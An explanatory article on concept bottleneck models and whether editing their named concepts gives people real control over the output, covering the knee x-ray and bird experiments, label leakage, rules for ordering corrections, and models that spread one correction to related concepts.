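# Whether interpretable-by-design AI models can be controlled through their concepts

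## What it means to control a model through its concepts

Most AI models turn an input into an answer through millions or billions of numbers that don't have to mean anything to a person. A concept-based model instead computes its answer from intermediate variables that people can name, such as "bone spur" for an x-ray or "toxic language" for a comment. People can read these variables to see what the answer rests on, which designers call transparency, and should be able to change the answer by changing the variables, which is control. Designers tend to promise both, but control is much harder to achieve.

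### The radiologist's correction

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives the example of a radiologist who grades knee osteoarthritis with the help of a model. The model computes ten clinical findings from an x-ray, including bone spurs, calcification and the narrowing of the joint space. From those ten numbers alone, it computes a grade on a four-step severity scale. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can set its value to "absent", and the second half of the model computes a new grade from the corrected findings. She doesn't have to retrain anything or work out the right grade herself. With an ordinary network, she could only accept or reject the grade.

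Each finding on that list is a concept: a property that a person can recognise and name, and that the model represents by a variable of its own. The number the model computes for how strongly the concept is present is the concept score. Write $x$ for the image, and let $g$ be the part of the network that turns $x$ into concept scores. The remaining part, $f$, turns the scores into the answer, and researchers call it the label predictor. The whole model is then

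$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

and the layer in the middle is a bottleneck, because nothing about the image reaches the answer except through it. A model of this form is a concept bottleneck model. Training one takes examples that carry both the right answer and the right concepts, so there are two things to measure afterwards: concept accuracy, which is how often the model gets the concepts right, and task accuracy, which is how often it gets the final answer right.

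An intervention replaces a concept's score, or the representation behind the score, with a chosen value and runs the rest of the model on that value. In newer designs, the representation is often a vector of numbers for each concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the general form, in which a scoring function reduces the vector to a number between 0 and 1 that approximates the probability that the concept is present, while the label predictor uses the vector itself. The vector can hold information that the score doesn't capture, a problem known as concept leakage.

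*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes two of the reasons people intervene on a concept. The radiologist sets a concept to its true value to correct a mistake. A researcher may instead set it to a constant to estimate how much the concept changes the model's answer on average. Someone who wants a text generator to write about coffee also chooses a constant, since there is no true value for how much a text should mention coffee.

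In every case the change happens inside the model, not in the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis, but correcting a wrong swelling score can still make the model's grade more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis.

Whether editing a concept changes the output depends on how the network connects the two. If a network computes the ten findings and the grade separately from the same image, the radiologist still sees a list of findings and a grade, but editing the findings does nothing to the grade, as Koh and colleagues point out. If the network computes the grade from the findings and the image together, an edit has some effect, but the model now has a side channel, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through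 the named concepts. The radiologist can delete the bone spur from the list while the pixels that looked like a bone spur still raise the grade. Even in a true bottleneck, which computes the grade from the findings alone, Koh and colleagues would not expect interventions to mean much where concept accuracy is low, because the variable called "bone spur" may be tracking something else.

### What building transparency in achieves

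The usual alternative is to train an opaque model, whose parts need not have any human meaning, and fit an explanation to it afterwards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the classic case against this. The explanation is a second model that approximates the first. Rudin argues that if the approximation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong in some cases. If the two models agree 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

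Matching outputs is not enough either, since two models can produce the same outputs from different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that relied on race to COMPAS, and accused COMPAS of relying on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so the fitted model could rely on race even if COMPAS did not.

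Her remedy is a model that is interpretable by design, built from stated parts that have a human meaning. Such a model need not be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which has roughly 130 factors.

This argument about faithfulness is hard to fault, but it concerns knowing what a model computes and finding its errors. Control takes almost no extra work in her examples because the inputs to a three-rule list are facts such as age. If a clerk corrects a typing error, the model applies its rules to the corrected value. Control is harder with an x-ray model because the findings on its list are themselves the output of a neural network that processes pixels. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional interpretable models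 assume their inputs already match human concepts, and that this assumption fails by default for images and text.

Rudin also discusses COMPAS, which ignores the seriousness of the current crime. She writes that if the formula were public, a judge could see this omission. Knowing about it would be useful, but the judge still could not correct it by adjusting a concept, because the model has no variable for seriousness.

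Understanding a model is easily confused with controlling it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends built-in explainability as a way of "enabling humans to exercise effective control based on understanding", though it adds that explanations should connect directly to control operations. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes transparency, which makes a system's workings available for inspection, from controllability, which concerns whether interventions achieve their intended effects. By that definition, inspection alone cannot establish that a system is controllable.

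Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the general reason, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence. Observations are on the lowest rung, interventions are above them, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case are at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. For example, a researcher might be able to predict from a language model's internal activity whether it will refuse a request. But some earlier part of the network may drive both the activity and the refusal, and then changing the activity would not change the refusal. A successful intervention shows an effect only on the prompts the researcher tried. It leaves open whether the effect will hold on new prompts and what exactly the edited numbers encode.

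A bottleneck makes the concept scores part of the computation that produces the answer. How much the scores affect the answer, and what they mean, are still open questions.

### Five tests of control

Controlling a model through its concepts requires that its output change when someone changes a concept. Barbiero and colleagues trained several small language models on simple stories, using the same underlying network design and the same 623 concepts, and all of them predicted the concepts accurately. One model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the concepts alone. Another also had an unrestricted side channel, and intervening on a concept in that model had, on average, only about a third as much effect on the next token. These are tiny models with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and the size of the gap may differ elsewhere, but the result shows that a model can predict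 its concepts accurately and still be much harder to control through them than another model that does the same.

The output also has to change in the intended direction. For a model that predicts labels, the standard measure is intervenability, or how much its answers improve when someone sets concepts to their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga treats this as a practical check on whether the model uses the concepts correctly. A text generator usually has no single right answer, so *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) instead counts how often an intervention succeeds. For example, if an operator raises the variable for references to Paris, the text should mention Paris more often.

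Editing a concept should change little beyond what was intended. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes miscalibration, where a model makes too much or too little of a requested change, from side effects, where it changes qualities nobody asked it to change. The paper studied language models' responses to requests, not edits to named concepts. It found that asking for a harder text, without mentioning formality, also produced a more formal one. Many users would not mind, since difficult prose is usually formal, but this is a problem for someone who wants a difficult, informal text. In the x-ray case, the equivalent would be a correction to the bone spur that also removed some of the evidence for a narrowed joint.

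The available concepts have to cover what the operator wants to change. Espinosa Zarlenga's example is an animal classifier whose list lacks "scales", a concept it needs in order to recognise a reptile. That is an incomplete concept set. The formal requirement for a complete one is

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

which says that for someone who already knows the concepts $C$, the input $X$ holds almost no further information about the answer $Y$. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incompleteness as the normal case in practice, because labels are expensive and it is hard to foresee every concept that a later task will need. The operator's wishes can reach further still. A radiologist might want to tell the model about an old fracture, and high accuracy on ten other findings will not help her if "fracture" is not among the concepts.

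Control also requires that the output stay good. Pushing an internal variable hard enough can force a topic into a text but ruin the text. Bhalla and colleagues therefore scored grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt as well as success, using simple topics such as chess, coffee and snow on four language models. Interventions often damaged coherence, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Their methods read concepts out of opaque models after training, and the models are now old (one was GPT-2), so the result doesn't show how well concepts that designers build in would work. It is still a good reason to measure quality separately. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) does this for steering, which means changing a generative model's output by altering its internal representations while it runs. The paper scores language quality, general capabilities and safety separately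 from success on the target.

### Knowing the effect and knowing the meaning

A model can respond to an edit exactly as predicted even when the label on the edited variable is wrong. This distinction between predictable effects and accurate labels is central to the account of what the company Guide Labs builds in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person reads. In its example, a variable labeled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. An operator may be able to use the model's arithmetic to predict perfectly how turning "sports" down will change the output, but doing so also turns down something about gender that the label doesn't mention.

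The same could happen to the radiologist. Rudin cites a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which describes the equipment rather than the patient. If a bone-spur score partly reflected that word, removing the score would also remove some of the equipment's influence.

Madsen and colleagues use "causal faithfulness" for a correct account of the effect and "semantic faithfulness" for a correct account of the meaning. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training meets five conditions. Nativeness, agreement and validity make up causal faithfulness, while interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness.

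| Condition | What it requires | How an x-ray model could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The named variables are part of the computation that produces the output | It computes the findings and the grade side by side |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, within a stated tolerance, before anyone runs it | Removing the bone spur lowers the grade by far more than the explanation implies |
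| Validity | Training has prepared the model for this kind of intervention | The radiologist enters a value far outside the range that occurred in training |
| Interpretation | The description accurately tells people what the variable encodes | The "bone spur" score also reflects the type of x-ray machine |
| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder | Most of the grade comes through a side channel |

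Agreement and coverage have a simple arithmetic behind them. A language model gives every candidate token $y$ a score $\ell_y$, and Madsen and colleagues arrange their model, Steerling-8B, so that the score is a sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the residual that belongs to no concept. Suppose a score of 5 consists of 2 from "sports", 2 from other concepts and 1 from the residual. Removing the "sports" term should leave 3. Agreement requires the model's actual output after the edit to be within a tolerance $\xi$ of that forecast. In an additive design, the score is the sum of its parts, so the forecast is exact and $\xi = 0$. Coverage in this example is four fifths, because concepts contribute 4 of the 5 points.

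Barbiero and colleagues set a stricter standard on that last point. They say the concepts should fully determine the output, so ideally there is no residual. They also require that a person be able to follow the rule combining the concepts, since a rule with a thousand conditions can be well defined and still useless. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition is narrower, since it guarantees particular kinds of explanation but does not make the whole network understandable.

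Meeting all five conditions would not guarantee control. A concept that barely affects the output can satisfy agreement perfectly, as can one that pushes the output the wrong way, provided the explanation reports the push correctly. Coverage measures the share of the prediction that passes through named concepts, so a model could reach 95 percent and still lack the concept the operator needs. None of the conditions measures the quality of the edited output, although validity should help by keeping edits within the range that training supports. The tests also don't check whether a concept's label is accurate. An output can respond to an edit in the right direction even if the label misdescribes what the operator changed, and a side effect on gender will show up only if somebody measures gender.

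The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not require that oversight to work through named concepts. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026, a high-risk system must, where appropriate, let the people who oversee it interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. It must also let them disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system. The rule does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

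## Overwriting a concept in an image classifier

The bottleneck is older than the 2020 paper that made it popular. By 2009 researchers were using lists of named attributes to recognise faces and animals, but neural networks that went straight from image to answer were soon more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea with a simple change to existing image networks. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and added a training penalty that pushed each unit to match its concept. Everything up to that layer becomes $g$, and the rest becomes the label predictor $f$. They then systematically tested how overwriting a concept score affects the answer.

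### Three ways to train the two halves

Training a network means adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. A bottleneck model has two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ compares the predicted concepts with the concept labels, and the task loss $L_Y$ compares the predicted answer with the right one. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of combining them.

Independent training fits the two halves separately:

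$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$, $c_i$ and $y_i$ are the image, the concept labels and the correct answer for training example $i$. The label predictor learns from the true concepts and receives the other half's predictions only when the finished model is in use.

Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, but then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces. This lets the label predictor adapt to systematic errors in those scores. For example, if $g$ tends to give healthy knees a bone-spur score of 0.3, $f$ can learn that 0.3 means healthy.

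Joint training adjusts both halves at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \left[ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \right]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight joint training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. As $\lambda$ grows, joint training approaches the sequential scheme, and as it shrinks towards zero, the model approaches an ordinary network trained without concepts. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for knee x-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds, the values that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

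### Putting in the new value

Suppose a label predictor estimates the chance of severe arthritis from two concept scores, both probabilities between 0 and 1:

$$\text{logit} = -2 + 3 \times \text{spur} + 1.5 \times \text{narrowing}$$

A logit is a raw score that can be any number. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns it into a probability. With a spur score of 0.9 and a narrowing score of 0.2, the logit is $-2 + 2.7 + 0.3 = 1$, which gives a 73 percent chance of severe disease. A radiologist who recognises the spur as an artefact sets its score to 0. The logit falls to $-1.7$ and the probability to 15 percent. The narrowing score stays at 0.2, because a standard bottleneck model doesn't revise one concept when somebody corrects another.

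Overwriting a concept is easy when the label predictor takes probabilities as input, because "absent" is 0 and "present" is 1. In Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers, the sequential and joint label predictors take the concepts' raw logits instead. No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so someone has to choose the replacement values. Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of each concept's training logits for "absent" and the 95th for "present", which keeps the new value within the range the label predictor was trained on.

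The choice still affects the result. Suppose the bone spur's logit is 2.2, a probability of 0.9, and the label predictor multiplies it by 0.8. If the 5th percentile is $-4$, the correction lowers the final logit by about 5. If it is $-8$, the correction lowers it by about 8, although both values mean that the spur is almost certainly absent. Koh and colleagues called the procedure ad hoc and suspected it partly explained why their sequential and joint bird models responded less well to corrections.

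### Knee x-rays and birds

The knee x-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows patients who have the disease or are at high risk of it. The data contain 36,369 observations (one knee at one visit) of 4,172 patients, and no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest severity grades, so the model predicts a grade from 0 to 3. Radiologists use the clinical findings directly when they assign this grade, so the concepts come close to defining the grade, which makes this a favourable setting for a bottleneck. Of the 18 recorded findings, Koh and colleagues kept the ten that were common enough for a network to learn.

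The other dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The model has to name the species from 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

The table gives the errors before any corrections. For knees, it reports root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of an error with large errors weighted more heavily. For birds, it reports the share of wrong answers.

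| Model | Knee grade, RMSE | Bird species, error | Knee concepts, RMSE | Bird concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |

The standard network has no concept layer, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors with a linear probe, a simple model fitted afterwards to predict concepts from the network's activity. The probe predicted concepts much less accurately than the bottleneck models did. Even an accurate probe would not have shown how to change one concept in the network without disturbing the others.

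The bottleneck models were no less accurate than the standard network on the knee task, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match it. On the bird task, the independent and sequential models had error rates about 6.5 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the joint model's was 2.4 points higher.

The bottleneck did help when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one type of background in training and shuffling the matches for the test. The standard network's error rose to 0.627, while the bottleneck models' errors were between 0.482 and 0.496. Many species share each attribute, so an attribute such as a black wing appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a poor predictor of it.

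A concept error of 3.4 percent across 112 attributes comes to nearly four mistakes per photograph. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a single wrong attribute increased task error on the bird data by 25 percent, so correcting attributes could reduce that error substantially.

### What the corrections achieved

In these experiments, a program rather than a person made the corrections, replacing the model's score for a concept with the true value from the dataset. Koh and colleagues recorded the error as the number of corrected concepts grew. Plotting the error against that number gives an intervention curve, which has become the standard way to show how well a model responds to corrections.

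In the knee test, the program corrected findings in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting two findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a large improvement on a four-grade scale. The bird test used a random order, which wastes corrections, and later work has looked for better orders.

The independent model improved the most. Its error was slightly higher than that of the other two at first, but was the lowest once the program had replaced all ten findings. Koh and colleagues attribute this to how the label predictors were trained. The independent model's predictor learned from true concepts, which are what a correction supplies. The sequential and joint models' predictors learned from predicted scores, so corrected values are less like their training inputs. In a joint knee model with $\lambda$ set to only 0.01, putting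 in the true findings slightly increased the error.

When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer, correcting concepts helped less, even though the two versions had about the same task and concept accuracy before any corrections. They could not explain the difference.

For birds, the program corrected attributes in groups, since a person looking at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a separate question about each possible colour. The gain was large only after the program had corrected several groups. The independent model again improved the most. The joint model that read raw logits started with the lowest species and concept errors of the three but did not improve, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the model that was hardest to correct.

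Koh and colleagues also trained a joint bird model whose label predictor took concept probabilities as input. This model did respond to corrections, but its error without them was 0.224 instead of 0.199. A designer might accept the higher error only if they expect people to correct the model often.

Koh and colleagues suggested, based on the knee results, that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, because most of the corrected values had come from a single radiologist's reading. They said it would take careful studies with people to establish this.

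### Labels that give away the species

The way Koh and colleagues prepared the labels makes the bird curves look better than they should. In the original data, a single non-expert crowdworker described each photograph, and the descriptions were noisy. One worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with the majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

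After this step, all photographs of a species share the same list of 112 values, and each species has its own list, so the list identifies the species. A program that "corrects" the wing colour therefore gives the model part of the information that identifies the right species, whether or not the photograph shows that colour. In principle, eight yes-or-no values can identify one species among 200, since $2^8 = 256$. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every attribute reduced the species error to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin images that medical experts annotated, correcting every concept still left an error of about 29 percent. With sequential or joint training, corrections on SkinCon increased the average error.

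Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, went back to the original descriptions of individual photographs, keeping the same 112 attributes, to measure how much the species labels add. The two sets of labels agreed in only about 82 percent of cases. Counting only descriptions the workers were sure of raised agreement to just 84 percent, so careless guessing is not the main cause of the disagreement. Often a part is out of view, or the bird differs from most of its species. Yet models trained on the species labels reach a concept accuracy of about 95 percent. To score that high, a model must sometimes report what is typical of the species when the photograph doesn't show it.

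Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to name the species from the ground-truth descriptions of each photograph. The best reached 37.5 percent accuracy, whereas the species labels allow 100 percent. The descriptions contain mistakes, so an expert's would probably support a higher figure, but the gap is large.

They did not test interventions, but their results suggest that correcting all of a model's scores would make it less accurate. A joint bottleneck model that they trained on the descriptions of individual photographs named 58 percent of species correctly from its own scores. If someone replaced all those scores with the true descriptions, the best label predictor they tried would get about 37.5 percent. Accuracy would fall because the model's scores carry information about the species that the descriptions lack.

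Shin and colleagues use the black tern as an example. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, but some have white ones, and the majority vote labels them all black. A model that calls a white-bellied tern's underparts black gets the species right, and a person who corrects this to white, as the photograph shows, can make the model get the species wrong. The researchers also worry about using majority votes to label data about people. If most physicians in a dataset are white, a model that predicts occupation might classify an Asian physician correctly only by getting the person's race wrong.

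Another convention in the bird test makes interventions look less effective. When a part is out of view, Koh and colleagues' program sets its attributes to 0, which the model treats as "absent". A black-winged tern whose wings are hidden is therefore marked as not having black wings. Shin and colleagues ran the procedure on photographs for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly, and the task error rose to more than seven times its starting level. The bird curves therefore combine a large artificial advantage with a smaller artificial handicap, and it is hard to say what they would look like without either.

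Koh and colleagues acknowledged much of this, calling the bird results optimistic because the test assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. The knee labels mostly avoid the problem because they belong to individual x-rays. But radiologists had assessed findings other than joint-space narrowing only in participants who reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers entered zeros for these findings in everyone else, so those participants' "true" findings partly reflect the grade itself. The knee result is still the better evidence that correcting a concept can improve an answer.

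### The bird test in 2026

Researchers still use the bird test, usually with the same 112 attributes. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports accuracy after correcting the top $k$ concepts. Absolute accuracies are hard to compare between papers, partly because they depend on how long each model was trained. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained the same joint model for 100 and for 1,000 passes through the data. Species accuracy was 70.8 percent with the shorter training and 79.5 percent with the longer, while concept accuracy rose only from 95.6 to 95.7 percent.

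Their intervention curves, which average five random orders of correction, show worse results than the early ones. For "soft" joint models, which pass graded scores to the label predictor, accuracy dipped markedly in the middle of the curve. It averaged 54.4 percent over the whole curve, well below the 70.8 percent they report for this type of model with no corrections. If both figures describe the same trained model, a user who corrected some of the attributes would often have been better off leaving them alone. "Hard" models, which first round each score to 0 or 1, started with low accuracy and improved slowly, but ended high. A training penalty on surplus information in the concept scores made the curves steadier and raised the soft model's average to about 65 percent.

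Galliamov and colleagues also replaced some of the attributes with random ones. With 16 random attributes, the soft model's average fell by less than four points, and with 64 it fell to 32 percent. The model depends on what the attributes contain, but many of them can be replaced before its average drops much.

The steepest curves come from models in which one correction changes other scores too. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, assigns each photograph a mixture of "latent classes", typical combinations of attributes that the model finds for itself. A correction shifts weight towards the classes that fit it:

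$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of class $k$ before the correction, $\pi_k'$ is its weight afterwards, and $L_k$ is the probability that class $k$ gives to the corrected value. For example, two equally likely classes, an all-black bird and a mixed one, might assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a black crown, and 0.8 and 0.2 to a black throat. If a person confirms the black crown, the weight of the all-black class rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This raises the score for a black throat from 0.5 to 0.74, although the person did not change that score directly.

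Park compared this with a hard bottleneck model and with an earlier "stochastic" design, which also lets corrections spread, but by approximation. A program corrected the most uncertain attributes first.

| Model | Species accuracy before correction | After five corrections | Average over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 67.3% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| Stochastic, two versions | 67.7–69.9% | 87.5% | 97.6–98.0% |
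| Latent class | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

Reaching 97 percent by correcting only five of 112 concepts is remarkable, but this is where labeling by species helps most. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a few labels reveal the rest, and a model that has learned which ones occur together can fill them in. Five corrections would reveal less if they described the bird in each photograph, because its wings may be hidden and bellies vary within a species.

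Park's other image datasets give some idea of how much less. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the model has 892 concepts whose labels come from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The latent class model, which looks almost perfect on birds, started at 40 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and averaged only 51 percent over all stages of correction. The stochastic model's accuracy fell after the first few corrections. The species labels can't account for the whole difference, because the automatic labels and a much smaller image network also make CIFAR-100 a harder test.

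Automatic labelling can also bring the bird problem back. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that uses an object detector to label images with concepts a language model has proposed. It found that the method's concept scores still carry hidden information about the answer because the labelling depends on the image's class.

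Sometimes a concept's name reveals the answer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a photograph that a model wrongly classified as a barbershop because it detected "a sign that says barbershop" where there was none. Setting that concept's contribution to "barbershop" to zero corrected the answer, but a user who can tell that the sign isn't there can probably tell that the picture doesn't show a barbershop.

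## Choosing which concepts to correct, and who corrects them

The program that produces an intervention curve can automatically correct all 112 attributes of a bird. A person has to look at the photograph for each one and will usually stop after a few. The result then depends on which concepts the person checks first and whether correcting them also improves the scores of the unchecked concepts. Unlike the program, people also make mistakes.

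### Which concept to check first

In 2023 Shin and colleagues compared six rules for setting the order.

| Rule | Concept it puts first |
|---|---|
| Random | Any concept |
| Least confident | The one with a score closest to 0.5 |
| Largest contribution | The one whose score contributes most to the current answer |
| Largest expected change | The one whose true value would, on average, change the answer most |
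| Largest expected gain in certainty | The one whose true value would, on average, leave the least uncertainty about the answer |
| Largest error | The one whose score is furthest from the truth |

Nobody could use the last rule in practice, since it requires knowing the true values in advance, but it gives the others something to be measured against. The expected-change rule gives each concept a priority

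$$r_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the concept's score, $\hat{y}$ is the current answer, and $\hat{y}_{i=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{i=1}$ are the answers the model would give with the concept absent or present. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

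The rules can rank concepts differently. In the earlier knee example, a spur score of 0.9 and a narrowing score of 0.2 gave a 73 percent chance of severe arthritis. The least-confident rule puts the narrowing first, because 0.2 is closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is. The expected-change rule puts the spur first, with a priority of 0.080 against 0.025. The model's score implies only a 10 percent chance that the spur is absent, but its absence would cut the estimate to 15 percent. Checking the narrowing could only move the estimate to 67 or 90 percent.

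On the bird data, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the program corrected the least confident scores first. A person would gain less from this ordering, because people would correct related attributes in groups. When the program did the same, it needed to correct 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the least confident first.

No rule did best in every case. On the skin images, the expected-change rule did best among those a person could use, though its advantage over random order was smaller than that of the best rule on the bird images. The certainty rule did worse than random order when Shin and colleagues trained the two halves of the model sequentially or jointly. They also generated artificial data to see what else changes the ranking. When each class had its own distinctive list of concepts, the certainty rule again did worse than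 random order, but when classes came in sets of ten with similar lists, it was the best usable rule. With such sets, the remaining task is to tell near-identical classes apart, and correcting one well-chosen concept can be enough.

Park found a similar reversal between datasets in 2026, using one of the stochastic models described below. After five corrections on birds, accuracy was 88 percent with the least-confident rule, 84 percent with the certainty rule and 76 percent in random order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the certainty rule reached 79 percent and the least-confident rule 71 percent. Random order gave 67 percent, below the 71 percent the model scored with no corrections. This happened even though every correction matched the dataset's labels.

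The expected-change and certainty rules run the label predictor about twice for every concept, or 226 times for a bird image. Shin and colleagues showed that correcting concepts in random order could be cheaper if human time cost less than those runs, but they regard this as hypothetical because an expert's time almost always costs more. A hospital could save more expert time by sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images. In Shin and colleagues' bird tests, giving hard images more corrections than easy ones worked better than giving every image the same number.

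### When one correction changes other scores

Park's latent class model is one of several designs in which correcting one concept also updates related ones. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler whose main colour the model has missed. If a user says that the bird is mostly yellow, the predicted probability of a yellow crown should rise too.

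Their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept logits, with a mean for each logit and a covariance for each pair. One version learns a single set of covariances for all images, and the other predicts a new set for each image. When a user fixes the first logit at $\eta_1'$, the mean of the second becomes

$$\mu_2' = \mu_2 + \rho\,\frac{s_2}{s_1}\,(\eta_1' - \mu_1)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the original means, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two logits. The same formula in matrix form handles several corrections and all the remaining concepts at once.

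Suppose the logit for "mostly yellow" has a mean of $-1$, a probability of 27 percent, and the logit for "yellow crown" has a mean of $-0.5$, or 38 percent. Both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.8. The user confirms that the bird is mostly yellow, and the model now needs a logit to represent that. Vandenhirtz and colleagues choose the value that fits the correction best within a 99 percent confidence region around the prediction. For a single concept, the region ends 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, so the logit moves from $-1$ to $1.58$. The crown's logit then moves to

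$$-0.5 + 0.8 \times 2.58 = 1.56$$

which is a probability of 83 percent. Its variance falls from 1 to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the model is also more certain about the crown than before. With a correlation of zero, the crown would have stayed at 38 percent.

The percentile method that Koh and colleagues used for raw logits could move a logit in the wrong direction here. If a concept's logit were already 4 and the 95th percentile of its training values were 3, confirming the concept would lower its logit, and every positively correlated concept would become less likely. The confidence region prevents this, but with it a single correction always moves the logit by 2.58 standard deviations, even if the user has only confirmed what the model predicted. Park's latent class model avoids this problem, because a correction that all the likely classes already predicted barely changes their weights.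 Park attributes the stochastic model's early losses on the CIFAR datasets to oversized shifts.

In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) instead train a small extra network that uses the scores after a correction to predict better values for the uncorrected concepts. The network never overwrites the user's corrections, and designers can add it to a trained model without retraining the rest.

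On birds, the realigned model reached its final accuracy of 93.9 percent after about 16 of 28 groups of corrections, compared with about 24 without realignment. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, it reached 98 percent after 12 corrections instead of 19. Much of the benefit came from using the updated scores to choose the next concept, which avoided asking the user about concepts the model could already infer.

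Realignment helped much less on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where accuracy stayed below 38 percent even after the program had corrected all eight concepts. Singhi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of concepts and their noisy labels. Another likely reason is that CelebA labels describe individual photographs, while the bird and AwA2 labels describe whole classes.

Propagation also reduces the user's control, because it changes concepts the user did not ask to change. A radiologist who deletes a bone spur may lower the narrowing score as well, because spurs and narrowing usually occur together. That helps with a typical knee but introduces an error when the joint is narrowed and has no spur. The interface would at least have to show her which other findings had changed.

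A person correcting a model cannot check every concept if some have no names. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add unnamed variables to the joint distribution to make up for an incomplete concept set. These variables form a side channel, but when someone corrects a named concept, the conditional-mean formula shifts them along with the other named concepts.

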